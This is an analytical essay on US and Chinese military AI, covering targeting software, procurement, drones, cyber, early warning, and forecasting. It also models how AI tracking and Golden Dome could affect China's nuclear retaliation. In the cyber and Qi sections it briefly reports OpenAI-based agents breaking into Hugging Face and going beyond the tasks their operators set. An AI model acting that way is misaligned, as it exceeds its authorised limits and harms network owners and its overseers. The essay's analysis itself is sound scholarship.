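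The American counterpart is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to let any sensor pass a target to any weapon, whichever services they belong to. Without such links, an Air Force drone's report of a hostile ship may have to pass through several headquarters and incompatible computer systems before it reaches a submarine with a missile in range. Under the plan, software would pick the best-placed weapon and suggest it to a commander within seconds. The Navy's contribution is Project Overmatch, which Mishra and colleagues describe as an effort to connect every sensor to every shooter.

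Both militaries want to collect more data, combine it and act on it sooner, and Qi Haotian has written that American planners foresee much the same kind of war without using the Chinese term. The two militaries differ more in what they want from the software. Probasco and colleagues note that PLA leaders see it partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses in their own officer corps. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises a magazine article by the same researchers, contrasts American systems for planning and managing forces with Chinese projects that would also predict social unrest abroad and manipulate an opponent's perceptions.

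### Intelligence and tracking

Tracking software first uses a model trained on thousands of labelled images to mark objects in a new satellite picture that look like ships or missile trucks. Other software then compares the picture with radar and radio signals and estimates whether an object is the same one detected ten minutes earlier. If the match holds over many observations, analysts have a track of the object's movements.

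The United States has used such software in combat, as its officers have confirmed on the record. Its main system, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a 2017 project to recognise objects in drone video and is now built by the data company Palantir. Manson (2026) reports in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that Maven draws on more than 150 data sources. A spokesman for Central Command, which ran the war, declined to name the AI tools used but told Manson that AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on verification.

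The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. He said in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) that necessity had pushed his command to apply machine learning tools it already had. His statements are good evidence that the tools were in use but weaker evidence of how well they worked, since delivery time does not measure how often the warnings were right.

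Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and these are the best public source for forecasting what China will field. Many are for maritime uses, such as software to track ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, recognise submarines from sonar, or produce three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. Others are for seeing through camouflage or helping a missile distinguish its target from the background. Most of these contracts were small and ran for three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. This suggests that the PLA is trying many cheap prototypes, of which a few may work.

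### Decision support and command

A decision-support system takes the tracks, adds information about friendly forces and the commander's aims, and produces a ranked list of options. The commander formally decides. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), relaying the *Washington Post*, describes how this worked before the attack on Iran. Maven, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, reportedly generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. After the strikes, the system helped assess the damage. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the programme.

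American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute. These totals do not separate the targets the software proposed from those planners had already listed. Other claims are harder to check. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says that in exercises, 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it does not say who measured this or how.

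Chinese units have asked for similar systems. Probasco and colleagues found one tender for a system to match intelligence from several sources by the target's location, and another for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. At the strategic level, units wanted software to forecast political tensions from news and social media.

Some sources also claim that China already has finished products. Ageev's *Китайский военный ИИ во время испытаний превзошел реальных командиров*, a Russian-language news item, reports that China's National University of Defense Technology tested a "digital chief of staff" against five officers with 12 years' service in simulated amphibious landings. It reports 43 percent faster decisions but doesn't make clear whether the software beat the officers or helped them decide faster. Either way, five officers in the developer's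 own simulation would be weak evidence. The item also says battalion commands are already introducing the software, but that claim has no independent support.

What PLA commanders may delegate to such software is a separate question. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's official newspaper. Between 2018 and 2025, articles asserting that a human commander has the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 to 153, while articles about AI in general grew more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. As Lim says, the counts show what the institution has committed itself to in public. They can't establish how a battalion commander with two minutes to choose would use a ranked list.

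The two countries' programmes also share some technical sources. Based on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese military researchers have used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own defence systems. Papers and patents are evidence of research, but they provide little evidence of deployment.

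### Uncrewed and autonomous platforms

An enemy can disable a remotely piloted drone by jamming its radio link. Onboard software can let the drone keep flying, recognise objects and continue its task until the link returns. In a swarm, the drones also divide the work among themselves. Each of these capabilities lets drones do more without a person. "Autonomous drones by 2028" could therefore mean anything from drones that hold a course to drones that choose whom to kill, so a forecast has to specify which tasks the drones will do on their own.

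On the American side, the chairman of Anduril, a weapons company, told Bloomberg that it supplied mostly defences against aircraft and drones in the Iran war. Mishra and colleagues describe uncrewed reconnaissance boats and the Air Force's "loyal wingman" concept, in which one operator directs several uncrewed aircraft. A Pentagon official denied in April that the department's AI picks its own targets, and none of this evidence shows that an American weapon did so in Iran.

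At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed systems including ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft intended to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder. The research it summarises also identified projects for swarms that would find targets and coordinate attacks on their own. A parade can show that the hardware exists, but not what its software can do. The evidence is better for logistics. *China’s Military AI Logistics*, from Homeland Security News Wire, reports that Chinese exercises in plateau, border and coastal regions have tested cargo drones and tracked supply vehicles together with AI scheduling tools. A joint forecast could probably start with supply vehicles, because neither side has much reason to hide them.

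### Cyber operations

A language model can read a program's code, look for a flaw, write an attack that exploits it and try again if the attack fails. A defender can use the same model to find and repair the flaw first. This makes military cyber work hard to forecast from the outside, because a unit that buys a model for defence also gets most of what it needs for attack.

The public American evidence is mostly doctrine. US Cyber Command's policy of "defending forward" means working inside foreign networks to disrupt attacks at their source, but forecasters cannot tell from the policy how much of that work AI does. The OpenAI-based agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed what commercial models can do, and a Chinese forecaster would reasonably assume that American cyber units can get models at least as good.

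The evidence on China consists of second-hand accounts of procurement records. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two US House committees. The committees found PLA interest in "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on cyber ranges, which are closed practice networks, and a request for servers to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in a command system. They also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, but did not know what was discussed. The committees' chairmen want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, which gives them a reason to stress the threat. Practising on a range is also still some way from conducting a real operation.

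### Early warning and nuclear command

Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars then follow the missile. Software could classify the launch faster, combine the readings and predict where the warhead will land. Elsewhere in NC3, it could spot an intruder in the network or find a surviving route for an order. None of these tasks requires a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

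Public evidence is thinnest here. Qi pointed out in 2021 that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles give defenders a reason to combine sensor data automatically. This incentive applies to both countries, but it isn't evidence that either has done so.

Probasco and colleagues found Chinese tenders that may be relevant, for algorithms that would let satellites in low orbits observe others in higher ones and would detect unusual changes of orbit. China could use these to protect its own satellites or to target American ones. The three researchers could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. A forecast for this family should have wide date ranges and low evidence grades.

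### Qi Haotian's argument, five years later

Qi argued in 2021 that AI disturbs stability through both its strengths and its weaknesses. The strengths he listed included software good enough to find a weaker country's nuclear forces, and he noted that mere belief in such software could be similarly destabilising. Precise conventional weapons could threaten nuclear targets, faster analysis would leave less time for diplomacy, and cyber defences could look like preparations for attack. Software designed only for efficiency might also recommend killing civilians.

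He also argues from game theory that rivals have more reason to cooperate if they expect to deal with each other many times, because whoever cheats now will be punished later. Nuclear retaliation guarantees at least one more round. A weapon expected to settle the conflict in one strike removes that round and much of the reason for restraint.

An AI system trained on past behaviour may fail when an opponent does something new or feeds it false data, and it could mistake a bluff for an attack. Its operators often cannot see how it reached an answer, so they may trust a wrong warning or dismiss a correct one. Qi added that a machine without moral judgment cannot tell which lessons of past wars it should learn.

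Better technology can reduce some of these dangers while increasing others. A more accurate tracking system, for example, is less likely to raise a false alarm but makes a first strike more likely to succeed. Two governments that both accept Qi's argument could still disagree about whether a given improvement helps stability.

Qi also thought that much of the expected transformation was myth. He divided battlefield awareness into perceiving, understanding and predicting, and doubted that machines could do much beyond perceiving, because they lacked common sense. He described all existing AI as narrow, with each system able to do only the task it was trained for, and suggested that the current family of algorithms, deep neural networks, might be running out of potential. But deep neural networks have since produced general-purpose language models. If the reports about Maven are right, one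 such model proposed targets, ranked them and helped to assess the damage in a single campaign.

He also said sensor data was stuck in incompatible systems. Central Command seems to have overcome much of that problem in Iran, though a war with China would probably put the satellites and radio links under heavier attack. His claim that AI cannot innovate in unfamiliar conditions looks weaker too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went well beyond any task their operators had set them, but what they did on a computer network is weaker evidence of how AI would perform on a battlefield where an experienced enemy is trying to mislead it.

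On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites media reports that US officials confirmed American involvement, and that the causes included outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so how much AI contributed is unknown. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

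Opaque systems also remain a problem. A language model can explain its answer fluently, but the explanation need not match the process that produced the answer. Qi warned that even with a human in the loop, the machine would shape what that human sees and believes. In the Iran case, for example, a thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This is not the time anyone spent on a single target, because many officers worked at once and planners had prepared some targets beforehand. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check that targets were legitimate.

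The war is also the best evidence for Qi's view that fast and decisive AI warfare is a myth. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the United States had achieved its military objectives in under 40 days, and by July he had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz. O'Connor quotes Feldstein as explaining that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Qi underestimated how much AI would speed up targeting, but he was right to doubt that speed would decide a war. Forecasts should therefore cover what a system can do without predicting who would win with it.

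### Making a joint forecast

Each delegation would first draft its own list of the military AI applications that either country might field, without seeing the other delegation's list. Each row would give an application's date range, its probability and the best kind of evidence available. The two sides would then exchange lists and compare them row by row.

Each row needs specific wording, because a forecast as vague as "AI-enabled tracking by 2030" can hardly turn out wrong. A better row would read: "By the end of 2029, American forces can follow a moving truck-mounted missile launcher for one hour without losing it, in at least half of attempts, in routine use." Three conditions must hold for that to happen, and each delegation can estimate the likelihood of each one separately. All the numbers in this table are invented.

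| Invented example | American draft | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Likely date range | 2028 to 2036 | 2027 to 2032 |
| Best evidence | Procurement records | Combat use in Iran |
| Sensors look often enough | 50% | 90% |
| If so, software recognises the launcher each time | 75% | 85% |
| If both, the data arrive in time to use | 80% | 90% |
| Probability by the end of 2029 | 30% | 69% |

The bottom line is the product of the three estimates above it. For the American draft, 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.80 gives 0.30. For the Chinese draft, 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 gives about 0.69. Most of this 39-point gap comes from different estimates about the sensors rather than about AI. If both sides assume that the sensors observe often enough, the American estimate rises to 60 percent and the Chinese one to about 77 percent.

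The delegations could then record a conditional forecast that American forces will probably have this ability by the end of 2029 if sensors observe often enough. The American delegates would not have to reveal how many satellites they have. The evidence grades also give the two sides something to discuss. The Chinese draft cites Iran, and an American could reply that striking buildings is a different task from following a hidden truck. The Chinese delegates might accept the point and lower their estimate, or question the Americans' motive for making it.

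Neither side will be able to check a row like this one in public, so some rows should be easier to settle, such as whether either government will announce by the end of 2027 that uncrewed wingman aircraft have joined a regular squadron. A standard scoring method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80 percent scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30 percent scores 0.49. After a couple of dozen rows, each side would have some idea of whose forecasts to take seriously, at least on matters that governments announce.

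### Where such forecasts go wrong

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, since the most important systems are the least likely to appear on either list. The Chinese tenders have the same gap, because they are unclassified and the PLA aimed them especially at companies new to it, so they probably over-represent small experiments. Governments also have reasons to bias their estimates. In the invented row, a high estimate from China would justify building more launchers, and a low one from the United States would make the tracking programme look harmless. Having each side forecast the other's forces from open sources may help, because its delegates can do that without discussing their own secrets.

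Another common mistake is to treat doctrine as evidence of capability. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Probasco and her colleagues work, has warned that most studies of military AI focus on what states hope to do, particularly in China's case. Its researchers examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from 2020 to get closer to what the PLA already had. Americans who read only the doctrine would also miss the obstacles that Chinese experts describe. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese articles about the difficulty of developing and deploying military AI.

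Translation can make the error worse. In a Chinese tender, the word for "target" may simply mean an object that software should detect, without implying an attack. Chinese readers could similarly misread the Pentagon's April doctrine, which describes a possible future in which AI initiates actions.

Forecasters also tend to assume that the other side shares their plans and habits. An American might expect the PLA to use AI to give junior officers more freedom, because many American officers would want that, but Xi may want to give them less. Investigations announced in January 2026 left him and a career discipline inspector as the only members of China's top military commission, and Lim argues that Xi is turning to AI partly because he does not trust his commanders.

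A Chinese forecaster could make the same mistake about American companies. Because Chinese law obliges firms to cooperate with the security services, the forecaster might see Anthropic as an arm of the Pentagon, when the two were openly in dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology within six months, even though the military was about to rely on it. Still, the assumption would not have been entirely wrong, since one person familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* that the government could use its legal powers to keep the model if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

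The Anthropic dispute also shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated, since a row that named Claude would have needed revising within six months. Rows should describe what a system does without naming the product, and each should have an expiry date. A row on cyber operations might need a review every three months, while one on wingman aircraft could probably last a year, because factories build aircraft more slowly than companies release new models.

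## Working out the effect on nuclear retaliation

Chinese nuclear experts fear that the United States could use sensors and AI software to find most of China's mobile missiles and submarines, then destroy them with precise weapons and use missile defences to intercept whatever China still managed to launch. The missile defences alarm them most. Li Bin explains in his Brookings essay that an American nuclear strike would leave China with very few weapons, so the United States would need only a small number of interceptors to deal with the rest. The strike and the interception are both forms of damage limitation, and whether Washington should pursue it is a separate question from whether it would work.

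In the 1980s, China relied on what Li calls "quantitative ambiguity", keeping the size of its very small nuclear force secret so that no attacker could be confident of having destroyed all of it. As American satellites got better at detecting missiles, secrecy about numbers was no longer enough, so China put missiles on trucks and submarines. AI might make this mobility insufficient too, by making the trucks and submarines easier to track.

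### What China would have to protect

China has about 620 nuclear warheads, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The American arsenal is at least six times as large. The United States and Russia each have around 3,700 to 4,400 warheads, with more than 1,700 deployed, according to figures from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI reported in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*.

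AI tracking would threaten only part of the Chinese force. The table groups China's weapons by whether an attacker would have to search for them, using counts from the same researchers' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

| Chinese force | Launchers | Warheads | Would an attacker have to search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | 343 | 221 | No, satellites show the silos |
| Long-range missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 | Yes |
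| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 | Yes, when the submarines are at sea |
| Regional missiles on trucks | 300 | 100 | Yes, but they can't reach the American mainland |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 | No, while they are at their bases |

Another 19 or so warheads are for missiles that China is still bringing into service. Of the 481 warheads on long-range missiles and submarines, 260 depend on the attacker not knowing where they are. The other 221 are in silos, where better tracking makes no difference.

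The silo figures are the least certain. Kristensen and colleagues could match the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to new silos. Commercial satellite images have not shown crews loading missiles into these silos on a large scale. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of them and will have over 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Official US estimates of China's nuclear arsenal may have been too low in recent years, but projections from earlier decades were too high. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, thinks official estimates have been too low, and quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that China had outpaced every previous estimate. But in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999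 it projected over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s.

### Finding and following a launcher

A sensor can detect a launcher only if it passes over while the launcher is in the open. AI helps because software can examine every image, including the thousands that human analysts would never have time to open. But it can't find a launcher that no satellite photographed, or one parked inside a mountain. Kristensen and colleagues argue that China's tunnels are decisive because, with launchers dispersed underground across large mountainous areas, even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles.

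Launchers are hard to identify because they are rare and other large vehicles are common. Suppose, for illustration, that a search area contains 20 launchers and 100,000 other large vehicles, and that the software recognises 95 percent of the launchers but mistakes one in a thousand of the other vehicles for a launcher. It would mark 19 launchers and 100 other vehicles, so a marked vehicle would have a 16 percent chance of being a launcher. Cutting the rate of mistaken markings to one in 10,000 would raise that chance to about 66 percent. Combining images with radar and radio signals can reduce these errors, and this is probably where AI helps identification most.

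The attacker then has to keep track of each launcher until a weapon arrives. If satellites look every ten minutes and the software matches the launcher correctly from one look to the next 98 percent of the time, the chance of an unbroken track is about 48 percent after six hours and 5 percent after a day. If the software improves to 99.5 percent, the chances rise to about 83 and 49 percent, so a small improvement in accuracy could make a large difference. The calculation assumes that the looks never stop. A tunnel, a long bridge or a jammed satellite could break the track, and a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres half an hour later.

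Submarines are detected mostly by sound, and AI can help pick out a propeller or a pump from the noise of waves, ships and animals. China's current missile submarines are relatively easy to hear. By one estimate that Kristensen and colleagues cite, the first of them were a hundred times louder than the quietest Russian or American ones, though later boats are probably quieter. All six use one base on Hainan Island. On 8 March 2026, an attacker could have located the whole fleet from satellite images, which showed four submarines docked there and two at a shipyard.

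In a war, China would probably keep its submarines in a protected area of the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea, behind its own ships and aircraft. Forces hunting them would have to fight their way in, and better software would not help much with that. But the submarines' newest missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, and can reach only its north-west from the Bohai. The planned Type 096 submarine should be quieter, and if it is as quiet as some experts expect, it could undo years of progress in detecting submarines by sound.

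Jiang Tianjiao's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* says there is too little unclassified analysis of how AI ties nuclear systems to those in space and cyberspace, and calls for more research on actual military applications. This criticism applies to tracking, where the general mechanisms are clear enough but nobody outside the two governments can say whether the match rate is 98 percent or 70 percent.

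### Striking and intercepting

A missile fired from the American mainland takes about half an hour to reach China. AI could help assign weapons to truck-mounted launchers and correct their aim in flight as new tracking data arrives. A nuclear warhead can also make up for poor tracking because its blast would destroy a truck several kilometres away, while a conventional weapon has to land much closer.

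The attack also has to hit its targets almost simultaneously, since Chinese commanders who survived the first hits would have strong reason to fire what was left. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from their launchers, and would probably distribute them as tension rose. The force would therefore be easiest to destroy before the crisis became serious, which makes the crisis less stable by giving an attacker an incentive to strike early.

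Software does little to help an attacker destroy the silos. They are about three kilometres apart, so a separate warhead would have to hit each one. Assigning two American warheads to each of the 320 new silos would use 640, more than a third of the number deployed. The silo fields are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so an attack on them would probably have to be nuclear. An attacker might try to disable some missiles through their computer networks, but could hardly be sure that this had worked. Chinese officials have also said privately in the past that China reserves the right to answer a conventional attack on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons.

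Interception is the last step, and at present it looks like the weakest. An interceptor can hit a missile while its engines are burning or try to hit the warhead later, as it coasts through space. While the engines burn, the missile is bright and hasn't yet released decoys, but this lasts only a few minutes. According to *The "Golden Dome"*, the abstract of a talk to the American Physical Society, a defence system would need about 45 seconds before it could fire even automatically, and usually 30 more to confirm that it was seeing an attack. AI might shorten the confirmation, but the interceptor would still have to travel the same distance to the missile.

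That distance makes orbiting interceptors very inefficient. They circle the earth continuously, so most are out of range when a missile is launched. Specialists measure this with the *absentee ratio*, which FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) defines as the share of the constellation able to intercept a missile at a given moment. Defending the continental United States would take 4,000 orbiting interceptors against one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 against ten, according to the talk's calculation, which assumes 30 seconds for a decision and one interceptor fired at each missile.

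The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates programme costs for Congress, reached a lower figure. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO's notional system would have 7,800 interceptors in space and could engage ten targets at once. The two calculations differ by a factor of five, presumably because they assume different interceptors and reaction times. Under either calculation, the system would fall far short of handling an attack by a few dozen missiles.

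Once a warhead is coasting through space, the defender has perhaps 20 minutes to intercept it, but the attacker can surround it with balloons and debris that follow the same path despite being much lighter. AI could look for small differences in heat, shape or wobble, provided that the sensors can measure them. A 2022 American Physical Society study, summarised by AIP, concluded that even North Korea's countermeasures would probably make this kind of interception unreliable. China's are likely to be better. The United States has hit an intercontinental-class missile in a test. But in Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*, Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the study group, said that no defence had been shown to reliably intercept even one such missile.

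### The state of Golden Dome

Golden Dome still consists mainly of plans, contracts and tests. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Pentagon aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and a complete system in 2035. The programme's deputy director said its command and control system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but the Pentagon has released few details of them.

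Trump's order of January 2025 called for defences against any kind of missile attack, including by peers such as China and Russia. The plan is more modest for now. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to attacks by rogue states and to "decapitation", meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the 2028 stage will mostly connect existing systems. Newer technologies, such as directed-energy weapons, will follow in the stage due by 2035.

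The orbital interceptors worry Chinese planners most, and they are also the least certain part of Golden Dome. Twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests by August. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* lists flight tests from 2027, an attempt to destroy a missile in flight in 2029, and purchases from 2030 if the systems succeed. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reported in May that Guetlein now treats the interceptors as optional, depending on whether industry can supply them affordably. Experts told Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome SBIs will need to be defended from adversary attack* (2025) that the interceptors would themselves need protection against missiles, lasers, jamming and cyberattack.

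Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty. Much of the gap probably exists because the estimates cover different systems. The CBO priced the system Trump's order describes, and the Pentagon refused to brief the CBO on what it plans to build. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion in special funding, but most of the 2027 request depended on a further special bill that Senate leaders do not expect to pass. Senate appropriators want to provide $9.4 billion through ordinary accounts instead. In August, Guetlein warned that the dispute put the programme at risk.

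The CBO's more expensive system could still fail against a full-scale Chinese attack. The Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* quotes the CBO's judgement that a peer "could" overwhelm the system, and its warning that engaging a target is not the same as defeating it. This doesn't undermine Li's argument, which is about the handful of missiles left after a first strike.

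### A worked example

The expected number of arriving warheads is the starting number, times the chance that a warhead survives attack, times the chance that it is not intercepted. The chance of surviving attack is 1 minus the product of two chances, that of being found and that of being destroyed if found. "Found" means detected, identified and still under track when the attacking weapon lands.

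In this illustrative calculation, China starts with 100 mobile warheads, the attacker destroys 90 percent of those it finds, and the defence intercepts 25 percent of those that China launches. If each warhead has a 0.3 chance of being found, about 55 arrive, or 100 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9) × 0.75. If better tracking raises that chance to 0.7, about 28 arrive, or 100 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) × 0.75.

A chance of 0.3 might come from detecting 90 percent of launchers, identifying 85 percent of those detected and keeping track of 40 percent of those identified. To reach 0.7, the attacker could raise the first two figures slightly, to 95 and 90 percent, and roughly double the third, to 82 percent. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from better tracking between observations.

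Fixed percentages don't account for the limited capacity of a real missile defence system, which might stop ten missiles whether China fires 12 or 70. The last column of the table assumes a defence that always stops the first ten warheads and no others.

| Chance of being found | Warheads surviving the strike | Arrivals, 25% intercepted | Arrivals, first ten intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73 | 55 | 63 |
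| 0.7 | 37 | 28 | 27 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The small defence hardly matters in the top row but stops nearly everything in the bottom one. (One warhead still gets through on average, because luck would sometimes leave China with more than ten.) These figures illustrate Li's concern. Americans can truthfully say that a defence of this size could not stop China's arsenal, and Chinese planners can also be right that it could stop what a first strike left behind, because the two claims describe different rows.

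### When every launcher fails together

A government deciding whether to trust its deterrent cares about the worst case as well as the average. If it has 24 launchers, each with a 0.63 chance of being lost (0.7 × 0.9), and the losses are independent, the chance of losing every launcher is 0.63²⁴, or about 1.5 in 100,000.

Launchers may not fail independently, though. They might all use the same type of radio, leave their garages at similar intervals before an exercise, or depend on fuel trucks that are easier to follow than the launchers themselves. Machine learning is good at finding such patterns in large amounts of data, including patterns a person might never notice. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that one tracking network finds every launcher at once. If it does, each launcher has a 0.9 chance of being destroyed, and the chance of losing all 24 is about 8 percent. The overall chance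 of losing all 24 this way is therefore 5 percent of 8 percent, which is 0.4 percent, or one in 250. That is more than 250 times the earlier figure, although the average number of launchers lost rises only from 15.1 to 15.4.

The chance of near-total loss, with three or fewer launchers surviving, also rises from about 0.8 percent to nearly 5 percent. Even a small missile defence might stop three missiles.

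No sane American president would start a nuclear war for a one-in-250 chance of escaping retaliation, so these figures do not make a first strike attractive. They matter more to Chinese planners, who know that an attacker might have found a flaw shared by all their launchers. If they can't find the flaw themselves, adding more launchers of the same kind won't remove the risk, so they have more reason to want different kinds of weapons or faster launch procedures.

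A shared failure can also hurt the attacker. If all its tracking depends on one model and China discovers a paint or cover that the model misreads, the attacker could lose every track on the same day and might not know it.

### Decoys, silos and better hiding

China can respond at several links in the chain. Decoys, for example, make the attacker waste weapons. If tracking finds all 24 launchers but cannot tell them apart from 72 dummies, and the attacker has 48 weapons, each launcher has a 50 percent chance of being targeted. Its chance of being destroyed falls from 90 to 45 percent. Good tracking software will make cheap dummies less useful, because it can compare how vehicles behave as well as how they look. A convincing dummy would need its own crew, escorts and radio traffic, which would cost much more than a painted truck.

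Concealment stops working once someone learns to see through it. In April and May 2024, covers appeared over more than 30 silos in the field at Yumen, in north-west China. Kristensen and colleagues, a small team using commercial images, worked out much of what the covers were there to hide. They noticed that the covers were too low for loading a missile, connected them with American intelligence reports of faulty silo lids, and concluded that crews were probably repairing the lids.

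China's most direct response would be a larger arsenal. In the worked example, once the chance of being found rose to 0.7, China would need about 197 mobile warheads instead of 100, roughly double, to restore the original 55 arrivals. On these invented figures, growth from 620 warheads to 1,000 would be more than enough if every new warhead went to a long-range missile on a truck, because that would triple the 188 warheads China has for such missiles now. But much of the growth seems to be going into silos, which tracking software cannot make any easier to find. If an attacker destroyed 90 percent of 320 loaded silos with one warhead each, 32 would survive, and about 24 warheads would arrive after the same 25 percent interception. The attack would also use up hundreds of American weapons.

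The defender can use AI too. Software could plan routes that keep launchers under cover when satellites pass, or test camouflage against image-recognition models before crews use it in the field. AI might be most valuable for spotting shared failures. If Chinese officers ran a tracking model on their own forces, they might discover the telltale fuel trucks before the Americans did. They would have to guess which sensors the Americans had, so they couldn't be sure of finding every pattern, but some of the most dangerous habits would be easy to change.

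China could also launch on warning, which would make the attacker's tracking useless. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards this posture and has about five early-warning satellites. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, because the same equipment would let China disperse its forces quickly without launching on warning. But they also describe a 2021 exercise in which a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the evacuation that standard procedure required. It is unclear from the account whether the unit's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

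### Why a false belief can do the same damage

In the worked example, the effects would be large if Chinese planners overestimated American tracking. Suppose the true chance of being found is 0.3 but they believe it is 0.7. They will build 197 warheads to be sure that 55 arrive, but about 108 would arrive. American planners, who know how poor their tracking is, then see an arsenal twice the size that retaliation seems to require, and some of them conclude that China wants it for coercion or a first strike.

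The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous in a crisis. If American leaders believed their tracking was much better than it was, they might attack expecting a few missiles to survive, and then face dozens.

AI makes both mistakes easier. China can count satellites and photograph interceptor bases, but it cannot see from outside that an update has raised a match rate from 98 to 99.5 percent. Politicians and contractors also have reasons to exaggerate. A Chinese planner reading Trump's 2025 order would prepare for a shield against China, and Guetlein's narrower priorities for 2028 would not reassure him much, because the larger system is still due by 2035. Fear of an American shield would not necessarily make Beijing more cautious. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*, the CBO found that a national defence might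 deter small attacks by a peer but could also lead the peer to launch larger ones.

### What the two sides would have to agree on

The first point is which step limits the attack, which changes as the technology improves and differs by weapon. In the worked example, when the chance of being found is 0.3, perfect weapons would reduce arrivals only from 55 to about 53, whereas better tracking would halve them. When the chance is 0.9, perfect weapons would cut arrivals from about 14 to about 8. For missiles on trucks, the hardest step is probably tracking them. For submarines in protected waters, it is getting close enough, and for silos, it is having enough weapons for the attack. Interception does little against any of them unless very few missiles survive. Delegates could accept most of this without revealing how well any system performs, since it follows from geography and physics.

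The two countries would find it harder to agree on how fast tracking and missile defence will improve. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the pace that matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and that this is slow enough for an agreement to remain useful for years. The argument is persuasive for improvements that need new satellites, crews or training, but weaker for a software update to an existing network, which might improve its tracking of every target within days. Golden Dome has dates that both sides can watch, such as the planned attempt to destroy a missile in 2029, but there are no comparable dates for tracking.

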